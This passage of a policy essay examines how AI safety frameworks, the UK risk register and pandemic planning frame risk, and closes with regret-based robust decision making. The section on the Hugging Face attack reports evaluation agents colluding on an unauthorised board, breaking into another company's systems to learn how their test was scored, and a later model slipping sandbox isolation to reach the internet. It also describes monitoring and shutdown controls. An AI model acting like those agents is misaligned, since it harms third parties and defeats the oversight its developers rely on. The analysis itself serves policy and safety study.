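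The last test excludes fewer slow harms than its name suggests, because a risk has to be only instantaneous or irremediable, not both. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people could lose their influence permanently, gradual disempowerment is irremediable and would pass. It would still fail on measurement, because testers can check whether a model finds software flaws but can't learn from questioning it whether voters will still have influence in 20 years.

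Severity removes harms that are large only when added together. Suppose criminals used AI to cheat a million people out of $2,000 each:

1,000,000 × $2,000 = $2 billion

The $2 billion total is twice California's financial threshold, but it wouldn't count because each fraud would normally be a separate incident. OpenAI's definition doesn't mention single incidents, but the total is about a hundredth of the sum it requires.

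OpenAI tracked political persuasion from its first framework in 2023 but removed it in 2025, saying that such risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. A year later, it included manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators, because the European code covers it. But OpenAI describes its approach as still "exploratory" and has not yet set tiers or a threshold for manipulation. It thinks that monitoring a model after release works better for this risk than testing it beforehand.

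### The case for short lists

Developers have a good reason to leave out risks they can't test for. For a threshold to work, someone has to be able to measure whether a model has reached it, and reaching it has to lead to an action agreed in advance. OpenAI puts risks that don't yet meet these conditions into "research categories", which it promises to study and develop tests for. It moved nuclear weapons there partly because nobody can fully study them without access to classified information.

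Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much work a usable definition takes. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at twice its normal rate. Anthropic defines this as achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. If developers normally get 3 times as much computing power and 3 times as much efficiency each year, their effective resources grow 9-fold. At double the rate they would grow:

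9 × 9 = 81-fold

Even then, the company has to judge whether automation plausibly caused much of the acceleration, because a larger staff or more computing power could also cause it. The gradual loss of human influence would be far harder to define this way.

Anthropic also wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It deals with other harms through its rules for users and its research on AI's social effects. This is reasonable, because a company that promised to halt development over every social harm connected with its products would either never release anything or stop taking its promises seriously.

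This argument justifies leaving slow harms out of a policy built on thresholds, but it doesn't justify having no plan for them. A government can count fraud complaints or track employment among young graduates without testing any models, and decide beforehand what it will do if the figures get worse. Developers could help by sharing what they know about how people use their products. Politicians may mistake the companies' lists for complete lists of what AI might do, because no other available lists are as detailed.

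Short lists also miss sudden dangers that nobody has imagined. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Measures against loss of control were also weak; companies typically described research they hoped to do.

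These scores call for some caution. Researchers at one organisation, SaferAI, scored the companies on criteria based on a proposal that one of the researchers had led. They judged the companies' written policies, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Several policies have changed since. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low marks don't simply reflect an impossible standard.

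### AI in the UK register

Company policies focus mainly on sudden harms, while the British government leans towards gradual ones, classing the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk. Officials can therefore consider much of what the companies leave out, including employment, public trust and dependence on a few suppliers, even when no single incident would kill 50 people.

Emergency planning suffers because the register's likelihood ratings and reasonable worst-case scenarios suit events that either happen or don't. A gradual change has no specific date, so officials can't rate it or plan for it in the same way. They may respond with a strategy or a new regulator, but that doesn't tell a duty officer what to do in an emergency.

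British planners would therefore probably treat an emergency caused by AI as another kind of emergency. If AI agents shut down a hospital's computers, the plans for cyberattacks would apply. Much of that preparation would work, because staff need paper records and backup systems no matter who or what caused the shutdown.

The plans would be less useful where the response depends on the cause. If a human gang is responsible, police look for people and seize their equipment. If the cause is AI agents running on a developer's computers, the quickest remedy may be for the developer to switch them off, so somebody in government needs to know whom to call and what to ask for. Officials might also need to know whether copies are running elsewhere and which company is renting out the computing power. A general AI entry among the chronic risks wouldn't put those arrangements in place, although officials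 have separately written scenarios for how AI might develop.

Britain could add an AI version to existing scenarios in its risk register, such as a cyberattack in which the attacker is a runaway AI system, and check whether anyone would have to act differently. It doesn't need a separate entry for every way AI might contribute to an emergency, which would make an already long list longer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

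Such an attack happened in July 2026, though it didn't cause a public emergency. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It described the events in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that August.

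METR investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that the evaluation involved about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

The attack came from an ordinary part of a developer's work. No terrorist or criminal was involved, and the agents don't seem to have been trying to take control of anything beyond what helped them with the test. The attack therefore differed from both of the usual accounts of AI risk, in which a malicious person misuses a model or an AI seeks power.

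After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar cases and found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, affecting three organisations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It is harder to blame one careless team when two developers made related mistakes at about the same time.

The incidents contradicted several assumptions that developers had relied on when they planned their tests.

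| Assumption | What happened | Changes at OpenAI that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox, meaning a sealed-off computing environment, will contain a model | Agents got out in July, and another model reached the internet in September | Several layers of isolation, and no live internet connection for the training of its most advanced models |
| The most serious danger begins at release | The models were still being tested or trained | Stronger safeguards at every stage of training |
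| Agents in separate runs will act separately | About 1,200 exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an attack | Automated review of what agents do and how they reason |
| Staff will learn of an escape quickly | OpenAI connected the attack to its agents a week after it ended | Alerts within 30 minutes, and a central way to stop models |

OpenAI had anticipated part of this in its 2025 framework. It warned that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's defences against every other risk, and it listed collusion between models and the systems meant to oversee them as a subject for research. It also required safeguards against misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, before large-scale internal use of any model with a "High" cyber rating. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, points out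 that only cyber capability triggered these safeguards.

OpenAI had named the danger 15 months earlier, so its framing was not narrow in the way that Britain's pandemic scenarios were. But it had not prepared for that danger at the stage where it appeared. A "High" rating required full safeguards before a model was deployed, and only the top rating, "Critical", required them throughout development. The newer governance framework, which OpenAI published six weeks before the attack, applies mainly to models it has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, when they might get around human oversight.

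Calling the attack a small catastrophe would also be wrong. Nobody has reported any deaths, and the known damage is far below the threshold in any of the policies or laws. The developers were deliberately testing their models' ability to attack, and The Free Press Journal notes that models seem most likely to carry out such attacks when developers have lowered the safeguards. Customers would use the released models under different conditions. Still, agents that broke into another company to learn about a test could presumably have done so for a worse reason, since the sandbox would have been no stronger.

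### What the companies changed

OpenAI announced its main changes in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it was responding both to the attack and to Astra, a model then in development. Eleven days earlier, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The attack therefore only partly explains the new safeguards, which OpenAI described as part of a wider tightening of standards.

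OpenAI paused work on some advanced models that could run code or reach the internet. It then built a monitoring system that flags suspicious activity and passes it to automated investigators, which examine the tools a model used and the reasoning behind its actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI also added controls during training to discourage models from deceiving people or trying to get around safeguards.

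*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI also paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said teams would be unable to continue their work until they met the new requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the company had realised its earlier safety assumptions were not strong enough.

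On 20 September a research model in training got through a gap in the new defences' network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The details come from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI concluded in the post that it could not rely on sandboxing alone.

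By then OpenAI had also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order. The control is in the computers that run the models, so research teams don't each need to build their own off switch. But someone has to notice the problem first, and the system works only on OpenAI's own machines, so it couldn't stop an agent that had copied itself elsewhere.

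Employees can also give models used inside the company access to its internal messages and code, and to the wider internet. Isolating these models helps less, because they need those connections to be useful. OpenAI says it relies more on live monitoring and on the models' alignment, their tendency to act as their developers intend. Alignment is harder for outsiders to check than monitoring.

OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 edition, it said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, and called for a halt to developing such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the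 model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which its maker has begun to fix.

The release may have been sensible, since defenders benefit from finding flaws before attackers do. However, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new edition of the framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and the 2025 edition doesn't say what safeguards a Critical model needs. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had restricted access to the model, but the published framework gave them no standard for judging whether the restrictions were enough.

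In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, arguing that less careful companies would set the pace if a careful one stopped alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards and that it added regular reports on overall risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the danger of misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, including Anthropic's own offices, and covers some unreleased models. Anthropic judges severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, but lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

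In October, a new Anthropic roadmap suggested that rules against releasing dangerous models might have to be combined with measures on the pace of research, and the company plans a framework for this by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). If the danger can begin during training, a rule that applies only at release comes too late to prevent it.

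### Who would act together?

Most of these changes were made inside one company, but the attack involved at least two. For several days, Hugging Face knew it had been broken into while OpenAI apparently didn't know that its own agents had done it. A faster alarm at OpenAI would help, and so would an agreed way for the victim of a strange attack to ask every large developer whether its agents might be responsible.

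Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Each company has triggers for its own decisions, sorted by type of hazard. Mengesha gives examples of events for which no policy had a clear trigger or response:

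- a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories
- large numbers of AI agents committing crimes or helping with them
- a model that copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself further
- serious psychological harm among vulnerable people who use AI for long periods

The third is awkward because nobody could easily tell how serious it was. The developer might want to keep the escape quiet while it investigated, and a cloud company might be hosting the copy without knowing it. Government officials might have the authority to act but not know where to look for the copy.

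Developers refer to one another in their policies, mostly to explain when they might relax their own precautions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided it says so publicly, judges that this won't meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic will follow some of its recommendations for the industry only if it is confident its rivals are doing the same. Both companies are candid about competition in these clauses, but the clauses don't specify what help a rival or a government could expect in an emergency.

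Other fields agreed on reporting rules and standard terms in advance. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries don't have to argue about terms during an accident. Mengesha accepts that AI is harder to fit into such schemes, because its harms cross the usual categories and there has been less time to build trust.

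The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expected the other to warn the public. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to public contracts or computing power, and those that failed to act when their own triggers were met could forfeit a bond.

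Nobody has tried this, so the case for it rests on comparisons with other fields and on experiments with climate games, in which players cooperated less when they didn't know at what point disaster would strike. Financial penalties for missing a trigger could also backfire, because they give companies a reason to set their triggers too high ever to be reached, or to describe them vaguely. Stelling and colleagues already found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as important as pausing development. Detailed plans could also help attackers, although Mengesha would allow access to be limited to the authority and the organisations involved.

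The registry would also cover only the scenarios the panel thought of. If its members wrote only about terrorists and stolen models, every organisation could file a good plan and still be unprepared for 700 agents trying to understand a test. A smaller start would avoid some of these problems. Developers and governments could agree on emergency contacts, decide who can order a shutdown, and hold a joint exercise in which no one is told at the start whose system is causing the problem.

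## Why do institutions hold on to one framing?

Ignorance explains few of the failures described so far. British officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak four years before Covid-19, and American officials kept buying anthrax vaccine long after masks looked like the better purchase. Researchers' explanations range from the limits of individual judgement to the way governments divide their work. Which explanation is right matters because a remedy for one problem may not fix another.

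### Missing branches

Engineers use a fault tree, a branching diagram, to list the ways something can fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice missing branches, using the familiar problem of a car that won't start.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw tree diagrams of the reasons a car might not start. One group's tree had six main causes: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine faults, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". Two more groups saw shorter trees, each missing a different three of the six causes. All the students were told that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility. Each student then estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips belonged under each branch.

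Students with the full tree put 7.8 of the 100 delays under "other". They attributed another 39 to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. A student whose tree lacked those three causes should therefore have put all of them under "other":

7.8 + 39 = 46.8

The figure for "other" only doubled, to about 15. The students had assigned roughly a fifth of the missing delays to "other" and most of the rest to the causes still listed. When the researchers repeated the study, people given a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A minister with an incomplete risk register might likewise overrate the listed dangers and underrate the total.

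Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. People in the 1978 experiments also judged a cause to be more important when it was split into two branches. This is a reason to be wary of a list like the American planning scenarios, most of which concerned terrorism.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined three possible reasons why people give too little weight to causes missing from a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a fault belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. It would be quite reasonable for an official to trust a list from the Cabinet Office in this way, but that trust would also mean that a more authoritative list gets less scrutiny.

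Past experience can limit people's imagination in a similar way. The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that people who managed property on flood plains treated the worst recent flood as roughly the worst they needed to worry about. British officials likewise used the small SARS outbreak to estimate what any new disease except influenza would do.

Specialists are often too sure of their estimates as well. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. In 1980, about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate their probability of failure.

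These results explain well how an incomplete list comes to look complete, but not as well why an institution keeps the list after someone has pointed out a gap. The students worked briefly on an unfamiliar diagram with nobody to correct them, whereas British officials had years and had discussed quarantine for a coronavirus in Exercise Alice.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" in a 1972 book about American foreign-policy disasters, such as the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He argued that members of a close-knit group can come to care more about agreeing than about weighing the alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake one another's silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects. Janis thought the danger was greatest when the group was under stress and cut off from outsiders, and when its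 leader announced a preference early.

Janis contrasted the Bay of Pigs invasion with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy consulted many of the same advisers but encouraged them to argue and sometimes stayed away from their meetings. Janis knew how both episodes had ended before he analysed them, which weakens an otherwise appealing comparison of similar people following different procedures. A historian who looked for silence and false agreement behind successful decisions would probably find them too.

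Experiments have given Janis's theory mixed support. In 1977 Matie Flowers varied how well the members of small teams knew each other and how their leaders behaved. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but closeness among members, which was central to Janis's account, made no clear difference. Ramon Aldag and Sally Riggs Fuller reviewed the research in 1993, found little support for the theory as a whole, and thought it owed much of its popularity to case studies of fiascos. The experiments don't refute Janis, because student teams don't face the pressure that a cabinet does, but they give more reason to worry about domineering leaders than about closeness among members.

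Hallett uses "groupthink" more loosely, to mean the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. At least nine witnesses, including David Cameron, Jeremy Hunt and Sir Christopher Whitty, blamed groupthink for some of Britain's poor preparation. Two explicitly rejected the idea: Dame Jenny Harries, then head of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, the inquiry's expert witness on public health structures.

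The sceptics have a good case, because if groupthink means only that officials shared a mistaken belief, it can't also explain why they believed it. Hallett herself writes that groupthink is "simply a description of an outcome", but she also names it as a partial cause of the failure to plan for mass testing and lockdowns. The diagnosis is also convenient for former ministers, since everyone in a group shares the blame. Hallett, however, places the main fault with the leaders of the organisations responsible for preparedness.

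Britain also lacked some of the conditions that Janis described. Ministers and officials changed jobs so often that departments forgot what earlier exercises had found, so they were unlikely to form a tight-knit group. Not everyone kept quiet, either, since two chief scientific advisers criticised the risk assessments in writing or in meetings. The American vaccination decision of 1976 fits his description better, because the experts kept their low estimates of the odds to themselves and the chairman passed over an awkward question.

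People may also challenge a detail without questioning the framing. During Exercise Cygnus, officials asked Hunt to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. He refused, and officials then wrote new procedures for such decisions. Hallett praises this, with some justification, as an example of what an outsider's challenge can achieve. But Hunt objected to only one step in an influenza plan, and the planners kept preparing for influenza.

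### Whose job is it?

Several scientists who advised the British government told Hallett that they had answered the questions put to them and had little time to consider others. Sir Peter Horby chaired NERVTAG, the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses. He said the health department largely set the content of the group's meetings and didn't encourage members to go further. The group did not advise on hypothetical future viruses. Sir Andrew Pollard, who chaired the committee on vaccination, said that as far as he knew the department had never asked it to consider a pandemic other than influenza, though its members had the expertise.

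Other committees covered diseases that spread from animals, or exposure to dangerous pathogens. SAGE, the scientific advisory group for emergencies, could bring the specialists together, but it normally met only once an emergency had begun. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on NERVTAG, later realised she had assumed other groups were discussing the subjects hers left out, without knowing whether they were.

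Each committee in this arrangement can do its job well and still leave a gap, because each has reason to think someone else is responsible for it. This can happen without anyone suppressing a doubt or conforming to a group.

Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, who chaired NERVTAG before Horby, defended the arrangement. He thought an advisory committee should keep to its brief and that departments should think harder about what they ask. His view has some merit, since a committee that chooses its own subjects may neglect one on which a minister urgently needs advice. Whitty suggested that advisers spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and 20% on their own, and Hallett agreed that they need this kind of freedom.

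The British government also gave each risk to a lead department. Pandemics went to the Department of Health and Social Care. This encouraged officials to treat them as a health problem and left the department dependent on others for many of the remedies. It needed the Home Office's cooperation to set up quarantine facilities at the border, and the Treasury's to pay people to stay at home. Either might reasonably have refused, and the health department had no authority to overrule them, so officials who expected a refusal had little incentive to include such measures in the plan.

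When several departments share a risk, it can end up that none of them takes responsibility for it. A government review of crisis planning in 2022 found that departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility for unfamiliar emergencies, and that the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to hand it over. Hallett wants to abolish the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole country and put the Cabinet Office in charge. This would help with disputes between departments, but the Cabinet Office had itself put aside other planning to prepare for a no-deal Brexit.

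Once a plan exists, officials measure their work against it. UK officials could have acted on every lesson from Exercise Cygnus and still had no plan to contain a new virus. In Wales, the board responsible for pandemic preparation seems to have decided to do nothing until the UK government updated its 2011 influenza strategy, which the government never did.

Staff and budgets come to depend on an institution's existing plan. The anthrax stockpile shows how hard it can be to stop paying for an old priority. Keeping a familiar plan also has advantages, because people already know their roles and a new scenario requires new training and equipment. An institution that revised its plans after every warning would have little time to practise them.

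### Plans that reassure

Public Health England had nine specialist teams supporting its preparedness work, covering subjects from mathematical modelling to disease-carrying insects. There were also two influenza boards. Together they did not provide a permanent capacity to handle a large-scale health emergency. Hallett found that the system produced groups and documents instead of infrastructure, and that officials used jargon to disguise unfinished work.

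In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans that organisations couldn't carry out "fantasy documents". When the public demands protection from something nobody knows how to control, an organisation can still produce a plan. Its main use is then to persuade people, often including the organisation's own staff, that the danger is under control. The planners, whom Clarke does not accuse of lying, tend to compare the unfamiliar disaster with one they understand, and the comparison hides how little they know.

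His examples include plans to evacuate American cities before a nuclear war and to clean up huge oil spills. In Alaska, the oil industry had promised to recover much of the oil from a very large spill, which nobody had ever done in open water. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service and reached the ship hours late. Crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

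Some British documents fit the description of a fantasy document. The 2018 *Biological Security Strategy* called the government's response system "swift, scalable and comprehensive" and able to cope with new risks as they emerged. At the time, the national public health agency had never planned for more than a few hundred cases. Officials cited a national plan for SARS for a decade, but the inquiry never received a copy.

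But Clarke's account doesn't fit everything the government wrote. The organisers of Cygnus reported that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic, so their report was probably not meant to reassure. Few outsiders saw it before Covid-19, though, whereas the 2018 strategy was public. It is also easy to call a plan a fantasy after it has failed. A fairer test is whether its owners had checked beforehand that the promised equipment and staff were available. An outsider could apply the same test to an AI developer's promise to stop a runaway model.

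### Attention after a shock

Preparing for a disease that might arrive in ten years always has to compete with responding to emergencies that are already happening, such as floods. Whitty told the inquiry that everyone wants scientific advice in an emergency, but that between emergencies advisers have to "elbow" their way in. Roger Hargreaves, a senior Cabinet Office official, counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced his colleagues to set other work aside.

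In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that politicians can consider only a few subjects at once and leave the rest to specialists. Those specialists share an understanding of the problem and usually change policy only slightly. When an accident or a campaign draws in newcomers, they describe the problem differently and take it to other committees or courts. Policy may then change sharply, after which attention moves on and the new arrangements become established.

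American nuclear power was one of their main cases. For years a small circle of officials and companies promoted it as cheap and modern. Opponents then drew attention to its dangers and found regulators and courts willing to listen, and the circle lost control. Later studies of public budgets found the pattern the theory predicts, with many tiny annual changes and more very large ones than a bell curve would produce.

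The press may reinforce this. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which two American newspapers carried about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Readers' estimates of how often people died from each cause followed the coverage closely. The researchers couldn't tell whether the papers had shaped their readers' views or reflected them.

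The theory fits American biodefence well. The anthrax letters of 2001 led to a new law within three years and to purchases that continued for two decades. A shock can therefore replace one narrow framing with another if officials act while everyone is still thinking about the attack.

British pandemic planning is harder to explain with Baumgartner and Jones's theory. SARS, swine flu, Ebola and MERS all gave the government a reason to reconsider, but influenza stayed at the centre of its plans. South Korea rewrote its laws after its own MERS outbreak, which Britain saw only from abroad. Deaths at home probably do more to change policy than deaths abroad. But the theory includes no rule for predicting how large or how close a shock must be, so it describes the pattern of change better than it forecasts the next change.

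### Pressure for one answer

Officials have to write one plan even when experts disagree. Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher, argues in *Keep it complex* (2010) that this leads officials to demand a single confident answer even where the evidence supports several. Experts cooperate by turning what they don't know into a probability, because it looks scientific and gives politicians something to cite.

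Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave narrow ranges of uncertainty or none at all. But results differed between studies by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges for different technologies overlapped so much that a politician could use them to justify almost any ranking. A minister who saw only one of the studies would not know how much they disagreed.

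More data may not settle such disagreements, because experts are sometimes answering different questions. One may ask whether a product is safe, and another whether it is worse than what we have now. Both questions can be sensible and lead to different advice. The British risk assessments mixed two questions when they set influenza deaths assuming no countermeasures beside deaths from other diseases assuming contact tracing.

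Stirling recommends "plural and conditional" advice. Experts would set out the reasonable interpretations of the evidence and the assumptions behind each, and politicians would take responsibility for choosing among them. He points to the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, which publishes its members' differing recommendations and still reaches a decision.

His own experience suggests that the demand for certainty may come more from officials than from ministers. In 1999 he and his colleagues mapped how leading advisers ranked options for genetically modified crops under different assumptions. Civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use", but Mo Mowlam, the minister responsible, welcomed them when he presented them to her. This is one researcher's account of work he wanted to promote, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. But Michael Gove and Hunt,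 both former ministers, also told the Covid inquiry that politicians should ask to hear about disagreements.

Whitty objected that asking ministers to choose between competing scientific opinions during an emergency would be unhelpful. He and Sir Patrick Vallance also said that SAGE's agreed advice usually described a range of possibilities. Hallett answers that ministers should hear the arguments before an emergency, when they have time to question them. That seems right for decisions such as whether to plan for quarantine, which nobody needed to rush in 2016.

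The volcano and earthquake specialist Willy Aspinall agrees that forcing experts into a consensus can do harm, according to Resources' *The Cooke Method a Route to More Reliable Expert Advice*. But he would rather measure their uncertainty than keep their views separate. He favours a method in which experts answer test questions with known answers, and those who judge their own uncertainty well get more weight. The seven embankment engineers would have scored badly on such a test. The method is useful when everyone is estimating the same quantity, such as the height of a flood, but much less useful when people disagree about which question to ask.

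### Matching the remedy to the obstacle

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same institution. They call for different remedies, each with its own weakness.

| Obstacle | Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| People overlook what a list omits | Have several teams list the dangers before they see the official register | Nobody may act on the new entries |
| People keep doubts to themselves | Collect estimates privately, and have the leader speak last | The doubts may never reach anyone with a budget |
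| No one owns the neglected risk | Give a named official the money, the authority and a deadline | The owner may see only the part their department can handle |
| The plan exists mainly to reassure | Test the equipment and staff without warning, and publish the results | Planners may promise less so that they pass |
| Attention fades after a shock | Commit money for several years, with regular reviews | The commitment may preserve the last shock's priorities |
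| Officials demand one answer | Publish rival interpretations with their assumptions | Someone still has to choose, and may choose badly |

Writing more scenarios is a popular way to add the possibilities that a narrow framing leaves out, but it achieves little where people expect to suffer for raising unwelcome ones. The minutes of a 2003 government panel on genetically modified crops recorded covert attempts to damage the career of Stirling, one of its members. A scientist who has watched that happen to a colleague may well keep quiet in a scenario workshop. Independent challengers from outside government can help, because their careers don't depend on the people they criticise.

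Open disagreement has little effect if no one has to respond to it. Exercise Alice and the ministers' 2017 discussion both produced sensible proposals for broader planning, but officials never carried out most of them.

In Britain, the evidence points more to unclear responsibility and competing work than to intolerance of dissent. A named official with a modest budget and a deadline for reporting back might have done more for quarantine planning than another exercise, but would still have needed the Home Office to agree to the border measures and the Treasury to pay for them.

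## How can preparations be chosen to work across many scenarios?

An official deciding what to buy can choose the plan with the lowest average loss if experts agree on the odds of each scenario, but if they disagree, the best plan may depend on whose odds the official uses. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have described two methods for this situation. In robust decision making, analysts compare plans across many possible futures. In capabilities-based planning, they work out what responders would need to be able to do in many different emergencies.

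### Antivirals or testing?

In an invented example, a health department can afford a stockpile of antiviral drugs for influenza or a system for testing and contact tracing, but not both. It can also do nothing. The figures are losses in billions of pounds, including the cost of the plan.

| Plan | Influenza pandemic | Coronavirus pandemic | No pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirals | 40 | 100 | 2 |
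| Testing and tracing | 60 | 50 | 3 |
| Nothing | 100 | 110 | 0 |

One group of experts puts the chance of an influenza pandemic over the planning period at 10% and that of a coronavirus pandemic at 3%, which leaves 87% for no pandemic. The expected loss with antivirals is then:

0.10 × 40 + 0.03 × 100 + 0.87 × 2 = 8.74

The same calculation gives 10.11 for testing and 13.30 for doing nothing, so the department buys antivirals. A second group gives influenza the same chance but puts the chance of a coronavirus pandemic at 6%, leaving 84% for no pandemic. The expected losses become 11.68 for antivirals, 11.52 for testing and 16.60 for doing nothing, so the department buys testing instead. Testing becomes the better choice once the chance of a coronavirus pandemic passes about 5.7%. In 2019 experts had only SARS and MERS to go on, neither of which had become a pandemic, so they could hardly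 have shown whether the true chance was above or below that.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, compare plans by their regret, an idea they take from the statistician L. J. Savage. Regret is the difference between how a plan turns out and how the best available plan would have turned out in the same future:

regret = loss under the chosen plan − lowest loss under any plan in that scenario

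In an influenza pandemic, antivirals are the best plan and lose 40. Testing loses 60, so its regret is 20.

| Plan | Regret: influenza | Regret: coronavirus | Regret: no pandemic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirals | 0 | 50 | 2 | 50 |
| Testing and tracing | 20 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Nothing | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Under Savage's "minimax regret" rule, the department chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. That plan is testing, which is never more than £20 billion worse than the best choice, whereas antivirals could be £50 billion worse. The rule doesn't use the odds, so the choice is the same whichever group of experts is right.

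Ignoring the odds is also the rule's main weakness. If the chance of a coronavirus pandemic were 1 in 10,000, the department would still buy testing under this rule, even though the expected loss would be 8.70 with testing and 5.81 with antivirals. Lempert and colleagues point out that the rule can lead to unreasonable choices when a very unlikely disaster dominates the comparison. It also causes problems in committees, because one member's view can count as much as a view everyone else shares, and members can influence the result by lying about how likely they think each future is. Lempert and colleagues therefore use regret mainly to find a plan's weak points, and leave people to judge how much those matter.

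### Searching for futures in which a plan fails

Three scenarios fit in a table, but real planners face far more. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast robust decision making with the usual practice of using models and data to describe a single best estimate of the future. The 2003 version of the method has roughly these steps:

1. The people with a stake in the decision list the actions they could take, the things they can't control, the ways they would measure success, and how all of these might affect one another.
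2. Analysts write a program that generates scenarios, each combining one possible future with one plan. They may run anything from hundreds to millions.
3. People study charts of where each plan does well or badly, and propose one that looks promising.
4. They use the computer to search for futures in which that plan has high regret.
5. They change the plan to cope with those futures, or add surprises that the program left out, and search again.
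6. They finish with a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, and a description of the futures in which it would fail.

The last step means that whoever approves the plan knows which risks they are accepting.

Analysts who used the method for pandemics could organise their scenarios by how fast a virus spreads, how many people it kills and whether people pass it on before they feel ill, rather than by disease. If British officials had varied the type of virus and the size of the outbreak separately, they would have produced the scenario they lacked, a large outbreak of something other than influenza. They might also have found that contact tracing fails whenever people infect others faster than tracers can reach them, which is more useful to know than the name of the virus.

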